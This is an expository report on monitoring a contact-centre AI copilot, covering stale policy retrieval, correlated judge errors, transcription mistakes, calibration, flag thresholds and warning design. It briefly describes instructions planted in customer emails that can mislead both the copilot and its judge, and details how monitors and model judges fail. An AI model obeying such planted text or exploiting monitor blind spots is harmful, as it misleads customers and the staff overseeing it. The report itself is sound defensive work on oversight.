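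Better retrieval helps when the knowledge base contains two versions of a policy. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that ordinary search scores a 30-day and a 60-day version as almost equally relevant to a question about refunds. It cites a version-tracking system that correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

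Yadav (2026) reports in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that ordinary retrieval returned superseded facts 15% to 40% of the time, and that a rule for retiring old facts cut this to almost zero. Yadav's company makes the product, so independent tests would be useful. In the refund example, neither system could help on Wednesday, because the new limit doesn't enter the knowledge base until Friday.

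Switching to a different company's model for the judge may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but also that accurate models share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different suppliers about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper models built specifically for judging and found that they tended to fail on the same cases as general language models. These results suggest that giving the monitor different information helps more than getting another model's judgment on the same information.

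Using different information for the check also helps against instructions planted in a customer's email, which can mislead both the copilot and the judge. For example, a rule that uses only the purchase date and the policy table doesn't take the email as input, so the planted instructions can't influence it.

### Transcription errors in voice calls

On phone calls, a transcription error can lead the copilot to answer the wrong question correctly. If a customer disputes a $15 charge but the transcript shows $50, the copilot may find a real $50 charge and suggest refunding it. A groundedness check that uses the same transcript would pass this suggestion.

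The usual measure of transcription quality, the word error rate, can hide such mistakes. One wrong word in twenty is an error rate of only 5%, even if that word is the amount. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) therefore counts errors in sums of money separately and examines whether systems mistook an offer of 18,500 for 18,000. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) measures the share of names and key terms that the software fails to transcribe in full.

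Errors often occur in the details a monitor most needs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found frequent problems with names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses in telecom and retail calls. *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, found that about two thirds of the errors were in names, numbers and specialist terms. A list of workplace terms helped with names and jargon, but less with numbers.

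Giving a second model the recording may not solve the problem. *Auto Review* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5, working from the audio, made mistakes similar to those of the transcription software, such as adding a zero to long codes or dropping digits from them. Comparing details with the customer record is more promising. If the order number in the transcript doesn't belong to the caller, the monitor can treat it as a likely mishearing. If the record doesn't show whether a detail is right, the agent may have to repeat it to the customer.

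### How long the agent can wait

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of a Salesforce copilot for insurance sales calls. The copilot took 2.8 seconds on average: 0.7 to detect the question, 0.8 to retrieve information and 1.3 to write the answer. They used only 20 questions and excluded the slow first run. The average also omits the 1.5 seconds of silence that they set the software to wait for before treating the customer's speech as finished. A real customer might therefore wait at least 4.3 seconds before the agent sees anything.

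Against that total, we can estimate how much delay each check would add.

| Check | When it can start | Extra wait after the copilot finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup | While the copilot retrieves articles | A few milliseconds |
| Whether the articles can answer the question | While the copilot writes | Usually none |
| Fast groundedness detectors | When the suggestion is complete | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds |
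| Judge with a short verdict | When the suggestion is complete | About 0.7 seconds |
| Several fresh answers | While the copilot writes | Often a second or more |

The times for the groundedness detectors come from Rathmayr and colleagues, who used a powerful data-centre chip and found that running two detectors at once slowed them by about a third. The estimate for the judge assumes the judge takes as long as the Salesforce copilot's question detector, which also makes one model call and returns a short result. A judge that reasons at length would take longer.

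For the second row, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, developed small models that judge whether a document can answer a question before the copilot starts writing. These models were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far faster. Using the similarity score that retrieval already produces takes even less computation. At The Home Depot, Veturi and colleagues found that 89% of articles retrieved for real company questions scored above 0.7, while almost 99% of those retrieved for irrelevant questions and messages such as "Hello" scored below it.

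The simplest design holds each suggestion until every check has finished. Waiting for the fast groundedness detectors would add at most about 7% to the 4.3 seconds, which an agent may not notice, but waiting for the judge would add about 16% on average and sometimes much more. When Veturi and colleagues added reasoning steps to their copilot, the slowest 5% of answers took at least 4.1 seconds, up from 0.9, which they judged too slow for live chats. A monitor that holds suggestions therefore needs a time limit, after which the agent sees the suggestion even if the checks haven't finished.

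Alternatively, the copilot can show the suggestion immediately and the monitor can add a flag later. Agents at Alibaba took six to eight seconds on average to decide what to do with a suggestion, so a flag that arrives within a second would often be in time. But it could come too late for the agents who click fastest, and they may be the ones who check least. On a call, the agent may already be reading the answer aloud when the flag appears.

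It seems best to finish some checks before the agent sees a suggestion and others afterward. The copilot can hold the suggestion until the rules and fast detectors have run, then show it while the judge finishes in the background. For a consequential action, such as a payment or cancellation, the software can keep the confirmation button inactive until the judge has finished. The agent can start talking to the customer in the meantime.

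Running a judge only when the cheaper checks are unsure may save money, but it misses errors. In Dubey's simulations, this approach needed only 6% of the judge calls, but with the judge's measured accuracy it found just 43% of the failures that judging every step would have caught. A monitor that relied on groundedness alone would miss the refund error, because that check gives the suggestion a wrong score with high confidence. The judge should therefore also review every suggestion with serious consequences, however safe it looks, and any that involve recently changed policies.

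### Combining the checks into one probability

The monitor has to combine its results into one score to decide whether to show the agent a flag. Ideally, this score is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of suggestions with a score of 20% turn out to be wrong.

Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong. The refund rule fires on 40% of wrong suggestions and 0.5% of correct ones, so when it fires, it multiplies the odds of an error by 40 / 0.5 = 80. The groundedness check passes 50% of wrong suggestions and 95% of correct ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 50 / 95, or about 0.53.

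The odds that the suggestion is risky start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. In the refund call, passing the groundedness check lowers them to 0.028, a probability of 2.7%. The refund rule then raises them to about 2.2, a probability of 69%. The monitor correctly treats the suggestion as risky even though it passed the groundedness check.

This calculation assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. If the company added two more groundedness checks that read the same outdated article, both would pass the suggestion. Multiplying by 0.53 twice more would lower the probability to 38%, even though the extra checks added no information.

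Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can reduce this double counting. It adds the results on a log-odds scale:

log-odds of an error = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the result of one check, and the method fits all the weights *b* together using past suggestions. Two checks that always agree share the weight that one would have had alone. The company can fit the weights to its audited suggestions, as long as each counts in proportion to the number of suggestions it represents. The example audit in the previous section found only 110 wrong suggestions, which is enough to set weights for a few checks but not for dozens.

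Averaging works well for similar checks. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of the classifier and the largest probe, the typical gap between the predicted and actual error rates was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the classifier alone and 7.3 for the probe alone. But averaging different kinds of checks can hide one serious failure among several passes. A sensible design would average the groundedness scores first, then enter the result in the regression with the outputs of the rules and the judge.

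The probabilities also depend on how common errors are in the calibration data. RAGTruth's test answers contain errors about 35% of the time. If a contact centre's suggestions are wrong 5% of the time but the errors otherwise look similar, a suggestion given a 50% score calibrated on RAGTruth has only about a 9% chance of being wrong. Adjusting *b*₀ corrects for this.

A monitor may need refitting when the copilot's model changes. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their probes ranked a model's answers almost as well when that model was left out of the training data. But Dubey's statistical monitor, which had learned the normal behaviour of one model, did no better than chance on another and wrongly flagged 75% of correct runs. Its AUROC rose to 0.885 after he recalibrated it on the new model. A contact centre that replaces its copilot's model should therefore audit a fresh sample of suggestions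 and refit the weights before it relies on the monitor's percentages.

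## Measuring the monitor and setting its threshold

To find out how well a monitor works, a company needs a set of past suggestions that someone has labelled right or wrong. It can then choose the score at which agents see a flag, based partly on how serious an error would be.

### Deciding which suggestions were wrong

The easiest labels to collect come from the agents. At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues train their critic on records of whether agents accepted or corrected each suggestion. The finished system automated 45% of sessions and cut average handling time by 39% without lowering the quality of support, so these records are useful. But a critic trained on them learns to predict what agents will accept. If the agent in the refund call accepts the 60-day answer, a monitor trained on that call learns to treat that answer as right.

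Comparing each suggestion with what the agent told the customer has the same flaw, because the two match when the agent repeats an error. It can also make a good suggestion look wrong, since agents often have information that the copilot doesn't.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in T-Tech's support for a referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. The team wanted to train a chatbot on human agents' past replies. First, a language model split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each one against the knowledge base and the customer records available to the chatbot. It found full support for only 74.8% of the claims, and 45.2% of the replies contained at least one claim or question without full support.

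Most of the unsupported claims were probably true. A manual review suggested that agents' own errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. About half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, and many of the rest relied on rules that the knowledge base didn't contain. For example, one reply mentioned a 96-hour wait for a status update. The model found no source for this, but an editor later added the rule to the knowledge base. An auditor using only the old version might have marked this correct reply as wrong.

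The model also overstated how many claims lacked support, because the researchers had tuned it to miss as few as possible. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the unsupported claims, but about a third of the claims it flagged were false alarms. If those rates held throughout, roughly 18% of the claims lacked support, rather than 25%.

The best labels for a monitor come from trained people who can see the full customer record and the policy in force at the time. T-Tech's quality assessors have to pass an exam on examples with known answers. When they compare systems, they don't know which one wrote an answer or how the automated judge scored it. An error category counts only if at least three of five assessors choose it. Stoianov and colleagues say this happens for about 95% of items. Five reviewers per suggestion is expensive, so a contact centre might use two and bring in a third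 when they disagree. It should hide the monitor's score from all of them, because seeing the score may influence their labels and make the monitor look better than it is.

The reviewers also need to agree on how serious an error has to be to count. In a live test of T-Tech's new chatbot, reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they assessed, while a separate review found critical errors in 0.7% of conversation segments. Switching from one definition to the other could change a company's base rate more than tenfold without any change in the copilot. It is safer to record both whether each suggestion was wrong and what would have happened if the agent had followed it.

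When wrong suggestions are rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can make a monitor look much worse than it is. Suppose 300 of 10,000 suggestions are wrong, and reviewers catch all of them but also mark 2% of the correct ones as wrong. That adds 194 false errors to the 300 real ones, so a perfect monitor would appear to catch only 61% of errors. Having a second person check every suggestion marked wrong would remove most of this distortion, and it would take little work because there are only 494 of them.

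Such mistakes can have mundane causes. At T-Tech, reviewers reported errors in 139 of 1,025 answers because the reviewing software had corrupted the currency symbols.

### Using a language model as the reviewer

A language model can label thousands of suggestions, which few companies would pay people to do. Stoianov and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 judge on those 1,025 answers. It flagged 74% of the answers that at least one human reviewer had marked as wrong, and 83% of its flags were on such answers.

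They then went through all 291 disagreements. The judge had missed a real error in 103 of them. In 70, the corrupted currency symbols had misled the human reviewers, and in 40 the reviewers had overlooked missing information that the chatbot was required to give. Another 67 were unsourced additions that reviewers considered harmless, and 11 had other causes. So the human labels were a poor standard for evaluating the judge until someone checked them. A company that uses a model to label suggestions should have people read a sample of the disagreements before deciding whether to trust the model or the human reviewers.

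The choice of judge model can also change the estimated error rate. When four models graded the same chatbot's answers, GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5% of them, GPT-5.5 8.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.7% and Kimi K3 1.5%. With all four judges, though, this chatbot had a lower estimated error rate than an alternative. A model judge may therefore be good enough to compare two copilots, but an error rate estimated by a single judge could be wrong by a factor of six.

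Irrelevant details can also influence a judge. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that score agents' work, using 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells contact-centre software. The models answered questions such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. They then answered again after the researchers changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the agent's name or a note calling the agent a trainee rather than a senior adviser.

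Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed. Information about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but the fairest models weren't necessarily the most accurate.

These models judged the conduct of agents rather than a copilot's suggestions, so the rates may differ for a monitor. Some verdicts might also have changed if the researchers had simply asked the same question twice. Still, if details about the agent influence the judge, its labels could make the copilot look less reliable when it helps trainees than when it helps experienced agents. The company can easily remove the agent's name, experience and past scores from the judge's input, which should work better than telling the judge to ignore them. It can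 also change these details in a few hundred transcripts and count how many labels change.

The model that supplies the labels should also not serve as a judge inside the monitor. Otherwise, any error it missed would count as a correct suggestion that the monitor had correctly left unflagged.

### A strict monitor and a loose one

With good labels, a company can calculate the monitor's sensitivity (the share of wrong suggestions it flags) and specificity (the share of correct suggestions it leaves unflagged). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

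Agents don't see either number directly. What they notice is precision, the share of flags that fall on wrong suggestions. This also depends on the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 200 agents see a total of 10,000 suggestions a day, of which 3% are wrong. The table uses these invented figures to compare a strict threshold with a loose one.

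| | Strict monitor | Loose monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 85% |
| Wrong suggestions flagged, out of 300 | 180 | 270 |
| Correct suggestions flagged, out of 9,700 | 194 | 1,455 |
| Total flags | 374 | 1,725 |
| Precision | 48% | 16% |
| Flags per agent per day | About 2 | About 9 |

With either monitor, an agent sees roughly one justified flag a day. The strict monitor adds about one false alarm a day, and the loose one adds about seven. The loose monitor's specificity is 85%, so it flags 15% of correct suggestions, and there are so many of those that the false alarms far outnumber the real errors.

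Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 90 more errors and produces 1,261 more false alarms, so only about one in 15 of the additional flags is right. A manager deciding whether to loosen the threshold should use that figure rather than the loose monitor's average precision of 16%, which makes the extra flags look more reliable than they are.

Precision also changes with the copilot's error rate. If the copilot improves until only 1% of its suggestions are wrong, the strict monitor's precision falls from 48% to 23%, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Agents would see more false alarms for each real error, and a manager who tracked only precision might conclude that the monitor had become worse.

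Reviewers can easily measure precision by reading a random sample of the flags. Calculating it from an estimate of specificity is much less reliable. In a random sample of 1,400 correct suggestions, a measured specificity of 98% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the precision in this example could be anywhere from 41% to 59%.

Sensitivity takes more work to measure, because reviewers have to check unflagged suggestions for errors that the monitor missed. The strict monitor leaves 9,626 suggestions unflagged each day, and 120 of them are wrong, so reviewers would have to read about 80 unflagged suggestions, on average, to find one missed error.

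If the company tests the monitor on its earlier audit, with the same weights, it should set aside part of the audit for testing, because a monitor will perform better on the suggestions used to fit it than on new ones. Even with all 110 wrong suggestions from the example audit, a sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of at least nine percentage points.

### Setting tiers by what an error would do

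The example so far treats every error alike. One way to separate errors is by how much authority the suggestion has, which Carter ranks on a three-rung ladder. A suggestion can inform the agent, for example by quoting a help article. It can recommend a decision, such as not escalating a complaint. Or it can commit the company to a change involving money, identity, policy or a legal position. Carter complains that most copilots present all three the same way, so agents get no sign when the stakes are higher.

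These make sensible severity tiers for a monitor, provided the company sorts suggestions by what would happen if the agent followed them, since their form can be misleading. If the customer in the refund call relies on the 60-day answer, the company has in effect promised her money, even though the answer looks like information because the agent only has to say it.

A statement alone can cost a company money, as it did in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the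 discount.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

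The case concerned a chatbot, and nobody at Air Canada had approved the answer. It would seem harder for a company to disown an employee's statement, but the decision doesn't settle how the law would treat an agent who relayed a copilot's mistake. The decision also has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, calls it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Air Canada also weakened its defence by not providing the contract terms it relied on.

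Even so, a contact centre would be wise to put statements about refunds, eligibility and deadlines in the top tier when a customer might act on them. Fixed rules can assign most tiers based on the topic and any proposed action. If the tier is unclear, the higher one is safer.

### When a flag is worth the interruption

A flag is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the interruptions and wrongful rejections it causes. We can compare them by adding up the expected harm from a single suggestion with and without a flag.

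Let *p* be the probability that the suggestion is wrong, and *L* the loss if the agent follows a wrong suggestion. Without a flag, the agent catches a wrong suggestion with probability *u*, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *u*)*L*.

With a flag, the agent catches a wrong suggestion with probability *f*, which reduces the expected loss to *p*(1 − *f*)*L*. The flag also costs *c*, the value of the time the interruption takes. If the suggestion is correct, which has probability 1 − *p*, the flag causes the agent to reject it with probability *d*, at a cost of *R*. The total expected cost of flagging is *c* + *p*(1 − *f*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*dR*.

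The monitor should flag the suggestion when this total is lower than the expected loss without a flag. Rearranging gives the rule:

*p*(*f* − *u*)*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*dR*

The left side is the loss that the flag prevents, and the right side is what the flag costs. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *dR*) / ((*f* − *u*)*L* + *dR*)

Suppose agents catch 20% of wrong suggestions without a flag and 60% with one. Each interruption costs $0.10, or about 12 seconds of an agent's time at $30 an hour. A flag on a correct suggestion causes agents to reject it 10% of the time, and each of these rejections costs $2, or about four minutes of work. The threshold for a $60 loss is then 0.30 / 24.20, or about 1.2%. For a $2 loss, it is 0.30 / 1.00, or 30%.

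The same 5% score can justify a flag on a refund but not on an awkward greeting. A single threshold therefore does badly, because one low enough to catch risky refund suggestions would fill the agent's screen with flags about trivial errors.

A company can estimate some of these values from data it already has. The monitor's calibrated score supplies *p*, and the audit supplies *u*, which is one minus the pass-through rate. Finance staff can estimate *L* from past refunds and complaints, including the time staff spent resolving them. It is harder to estimate *f* and *d* because they describe how agents respond to flags, and the company hasn't shown agents any flags yet. Until it has tested flags with agents, it should try several plausible values.

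Flags prevent fewer additional errors when agents already catch most of them, and this can raise the threshold considerably. In the example audit, agents stopped about 76% of wrong suggestions without any flags, largely because they ignored most suggestions. If flags raised that share to 88%, the threshold for a $60 loss would be 4.1% instead of 1.2%.

Very low thresholds also require more accuracy than most monitors can provide. A company with 110 labelled errors can't reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

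### What happens when agents respond less

The rule evaluates each flag separately and treats *f* as fixed. But *f* may fall as the number of flags grows, because each false alarm could make the agent less likely to heed the next flag.

If 3% of suggestions are wrong, even a refund suggestion with no particular warning signs would exceed the 1.2% threshold. The monitor would flag almost every refund, so agents couldn't use the flags to decide where to look. They would be unlikely to keep catching 60% of the errors.

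We can estimate how far their response would have to fall for the strict monitor to become the better choice. Suppose every error in the earlier example would cost $60. If *f* stays at 0.6, the loose monitor saves about $6,020 a day after the costs of interruptions and wrongful rejections, and the strict one saves about $4,240. But if the extra flags push *f* below about 0.49 for the loose monitor, the strict one saves more. If every error would cost only $2, the strict monitor saves about $70 a day, while the loose one loses almost $250 even if agents remain just as attentive.

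A better design uses the loose threshold only where errors would be most serious. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 suggestions fall into the top tier, and the monitor performs equally well in every tier. Using the loose threshold for these and the strict one for the rest produces about 509 flags a day, or 2.5 per agent. The monitor then flags 90% of the most serious errors, and agents see less than a third as many flags as with the loose threshold everywhere.

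The company could also limit the number of flags, for example to three per agent per day on average, and use them for the suggestions where a flag has the highest expected net benefit. The limit would be a guess until the company has measured how its own agents respond, but unlike the basic rule, it accounts for agents' limited attention.

### When to block a suggestion instead

Sometimes the monitor should block a suggestion, by withholding it or preventing the action until someone with authority approves it. Blocking stops errors that agents would make despite a flag, but it delays correct suggestions that they would have followed.

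If a block interrupts the agent for as long as a flag, stops every wrong suggestion and costs *R* whenever the suggestion was correct, then it is better than a flag when:

*p*(1 − *f*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*R*

The table applies both rules to the three tiers, using the same values as before. The losses are again invented, with $15 as an intermediate value.

| Tier | Loss from an error | Flag when the risk is | Block when the risk is |
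|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | $2 | 30% to 69% | Above 69% |
| Recommend | $15 | 4.8% to 23% | Above 23% |
| Commit | $60 | 1.2% to 7% | Above 7% |

Flags are therefore most useful for intermediate risks, where an agent's judgment can still separate good suggestions from bad ones. That range shrinks if agents pay less attention to flags. If *f* falls to 0.3, flagging is never the best choice when the loss is $60. The company would do better to block suggestions with a risk above about 4.2% and show the rest without a flag.

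In the refund call, the example monitor gave the suggestion a 69% chance of being wrong, far above the 7% needed to justify a block. The policy table shows a 30-day limit, so the agent has little to decide unless the customer has an exception. The copilot could withhold the 60-day answer, show the new limit and let the agent ask a manager about exceptions.

The case for blocking is also strong when the agent lacks the authority to decide. If only a manager may waive a late fee, a flag leaves the decision with someone who isn't allowed to make it. Carter similarly argues that refunds above a set amount should stop until someone with the right authority steps in. Blocking also suits payments that the company can't recover and changes to a customer's identity details, because discovering the error later may not undo the harm.

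But Carter goes further, calling for a hard stop on anything that commits money, identity or policy. If 1,000 suggestions a day fall into this group and each approval takes one minute, supervisors would spend almost 17 hours a day on approvals, the work of about two full-time people. Customers would also have to wait, mostly for suggestions that were correct. A company that can't staff this should reserve blocks for clear rule breaches and the highest-risk suggestions, and flag the rest.

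Blocks also need a quick way around them, because the monitor will sometimes be wrong. An agent who knows that a manager has extended the customer's refund period can continue past a flag, but with a block has to find someone to approve the refund while the customer waits. If this takes too long, agents may start processing refunds outside the copilot, where the monitor can't check them.

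## Designing the flag the agent sees

The best threshold depends on how agents respond to flags, and the flag's design affects how they respond. A good design helps agents work out which suggestions are wrong without making them suspicious of every suggestion.

Researchers have compared many of the design options, but mostly in online experiments where participants had no customer waiting. Some participants had up to five minutes per decision, while Alibaba's agents took six to eight seconds. The experiments are a better guide to which designs help than to how many errors those designs would prevent in a contact centre, where flags that take long to read will probably work less well than they did in the experiments.

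### Withholding the suggestion or showing it with a warning

Withholding a suggestion prevents the agent from relaying it, while a warning has to counteract wording the agent has already read. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about a short story and found that their answers resembled the AI's text more closely when they had seen a complete AI answer. An agent who has read "60 days" may likewise repeat it without copying the suggestion.

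The drawback is that agents lose help they would have used, and they may lose patience with a copilot that often makes no suggestion. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes abstains from giving advice. They recruited 600 people online and kept the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

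The researchers told 242 participants that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. On two of decisions three through six, these people saw only the message "No advice available." The other 213 received advice every time. On two of those middle decisions, if they had already picked a good option, the AI recommended a different good one. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

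The AI abstained at random, and its advice was equally good in both groups, so the experiment tests the experience of using a selective adviser rather than a detector that removes bad advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted by self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Advice accepted by everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort reported by self-rated experts, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.14 |
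| Mental effort reported by everyone else, from 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The self-rated experts, the 115 participants who scored their own financial skills highest, accepted 15 percentage points more advice after the AI had abstained. The other 340 accepted about 5 points less, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant.

Abstention seems to have kept the experts from becoming less receptive to advice, rather than making them more receptive. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where an expert's first answer was wrong. Before any abstention, the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates, 60.6% with the selective AI and 56.7% with the constant one. Afterwards, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%. The experts who always received advice had started to ignore it, even though it was good.

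The researchers' explanation is that experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgment. The effort ratings fit this, but effort accounts for only an estimated 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference. The constant adviser may also have annoyed experts by steering them away from good answers. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of these disagreements and later acceptance, though with so few experts they could have missed a modest one. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention, so confidence seems to matter more than skill.

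This is some evidence that withholding suggestions needn't put off confident contact-centre agents. Less confident agents may miss the help, so a company should look at the two groups separately. The experiment can't show whether withholding suggestions helps anyone catch errors, because all the advice was correct. In a contact centre, greater acceptance is only good if most of the remaining suggestions are right.

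Withholding the suggestion might not prevent the mistake in the refund call. An agent who sees "No advice available" may search the knowledge base, find the old article and promise the refund anyway. A withheld suggestion therefore needs a replacement, such as the current policy line. For suggestions that don't justify a block, one compromise is to collapse the text beneath the flag, so that the agent reads the reason for doubt first and can open the suggestion with a click.

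### A general caution or the exact doubtful claim

Many AI products carry a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. This is true, but it doesn't help an agent decide which suggestions to check. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), two studies found that general warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of real and fake videos alike, because they couldn't tell them apart. In a contact centre, the same effect would lead agents to catch more wrong suggestions but also reject more correct ones.

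Warnings that give more context may work better. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also describe a study of warning labels on Twitter. Overall, the labels did not affect how much people interacted with posts, but contextual or well-explained labels could reduce interaction.

A flag can also highlight the doubtful words. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights faulty arguments in online comments and explains the fault when the reader points at the highlighted text. In a trial with 18 people, it made readers more attentive and more cynical about the comments. Some disliked it, and participants noticed that it missed problems and flagged sound arguments. This suggests that highlights attract attention, but the trial was too small to show how they affect the number of errors people accept.

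The practical argument for highlighting is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. An agent can check one number in a few seconds, but not every claim in a paragraph. In the refund call, the monitor should highlight only "60 days". If the suggestion omits something, there are no words to highlight, so the flag should identify the missing statement. A monitor that can't identify a specific problem can give only a vague warning, which is a reason to reserve such flags for suggestions where an error would be serious.

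Whether the flag is labeled as coming from software probably matters less. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared false news items with no warning and with warnings attributed to different sources, including fact checkers, other users and an AI. All the warnings reduced trust in the false items, and those from the AI were slightly more effective overall, but not all of them made people less willing to share the items. An agent might similarly doubt a suggestion and still relay it, so a company testing a flag should record what agents do as well as what they believe.

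### A confidence figure or words

A monitor that produces calibrated probabilities could show them to the agent. People do respond to such figures. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI that judged each one true or false. Participants could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the AI displayed a certainty above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it displayed a lower one.

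The researchers in this experiment had balanced high and low certainty across correct and incorrect verdicts, so the confidence figure did not indicate whether a verdict was right. People followed it anyway. A confidence figure can therefore mislead agents as easily as help them if the monitor is badly calibrated, which may happen after the copilot's model changes.

Even an accurate percentage gives the agent little to act on. An agent who sees "69%" beside the refund suggestion has to remember whether it measures risk or confidence, decide whether it is high, and find out what might be wrong with the suggestion. The percentage is more useful to the people who set the threshold for flagging.

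The alternative is to express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied AI answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Welzel and Vincent's summary, people became less likely to rely on incorrect answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. First-person doubt may work because it sounds like a colleague speaking. It would presumably also make agents hesitate over correct suggestions.

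Hedges within a suggestion cause a problem when the agent can send it with one click. If the copilot writes "I'm not sure, but you should qualify for a refund," the customer may see the hedge and still read the message as a promise. The flag should show the doubt outside the text that the agent can send, with an instruction such as "Check the refund limit before you answer."

### A reason to doubt the suggestion or the source itself

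An explanation could help agents catch errors by exposing bad reasoning, or it could make a wrong suggestion more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI advised them on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw a written explanation of its advice. Some also saw the advice split into two verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications.

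Warren and colleagues also varied the explanations in their experiment. One group saw an argument for the AI's verdict, another saw an account of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither. The table shows how often people made each kind of mistake in the two experiments. In the results from Warren and colleagues, choosing to do more research counts as not following the advice.

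| Experiment | What people saw | Followed wrong advice | Did not follow correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 60.0% | 30.1% |
| | Explanation | 62.3% | 25.4% |
| | Two verdicts agreed, but hidden | 62.5% | 29.2% |
| | Two verdicts agreed and shown | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| | Two verdicts conflicted, but hidden | 53.8% | 31.2% |
| | Two verdicts conflicted and shown | 53.3% | 30.6% |
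| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | 35.5% | 27.2% |
| | Argument for the verdict | 39.5% | 23.9% |
| | Account of the uncertainty | 32.1% | 28.6% |

In the car experiment, explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice but had no clear effect on how much wrong advice they followed. In the fact-checking experiment, the differences between the groups could all be due to chance, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. Neither result suggests that agents would catch more errors if the copilot gave reasons for its suggestions.

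The split advice had a worse effect. When the two verdicts agreed, displaying them raised the share of wrong advice that people followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was no more accurate in these cases than when the verdicts conflicted. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. When the verdicts conflicted, displaying them made almost no difference.

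This is a reason not to show agents the results of a monitor's individual checks. The 60-day answer could pass both the groundedness check and the judge, and the two green ticks would reassure the agent about a wrong answer. Mixed results might not help either, since participants didn't use the conflicts they saw. It is better for the flag to explain the conflict in words, such as "The article gives 60 days, but the limit has been 30 since Monday."

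A flag that gives reasons against the advice looks more promising. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran experiments in which members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Trust strongly affected their later choices. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

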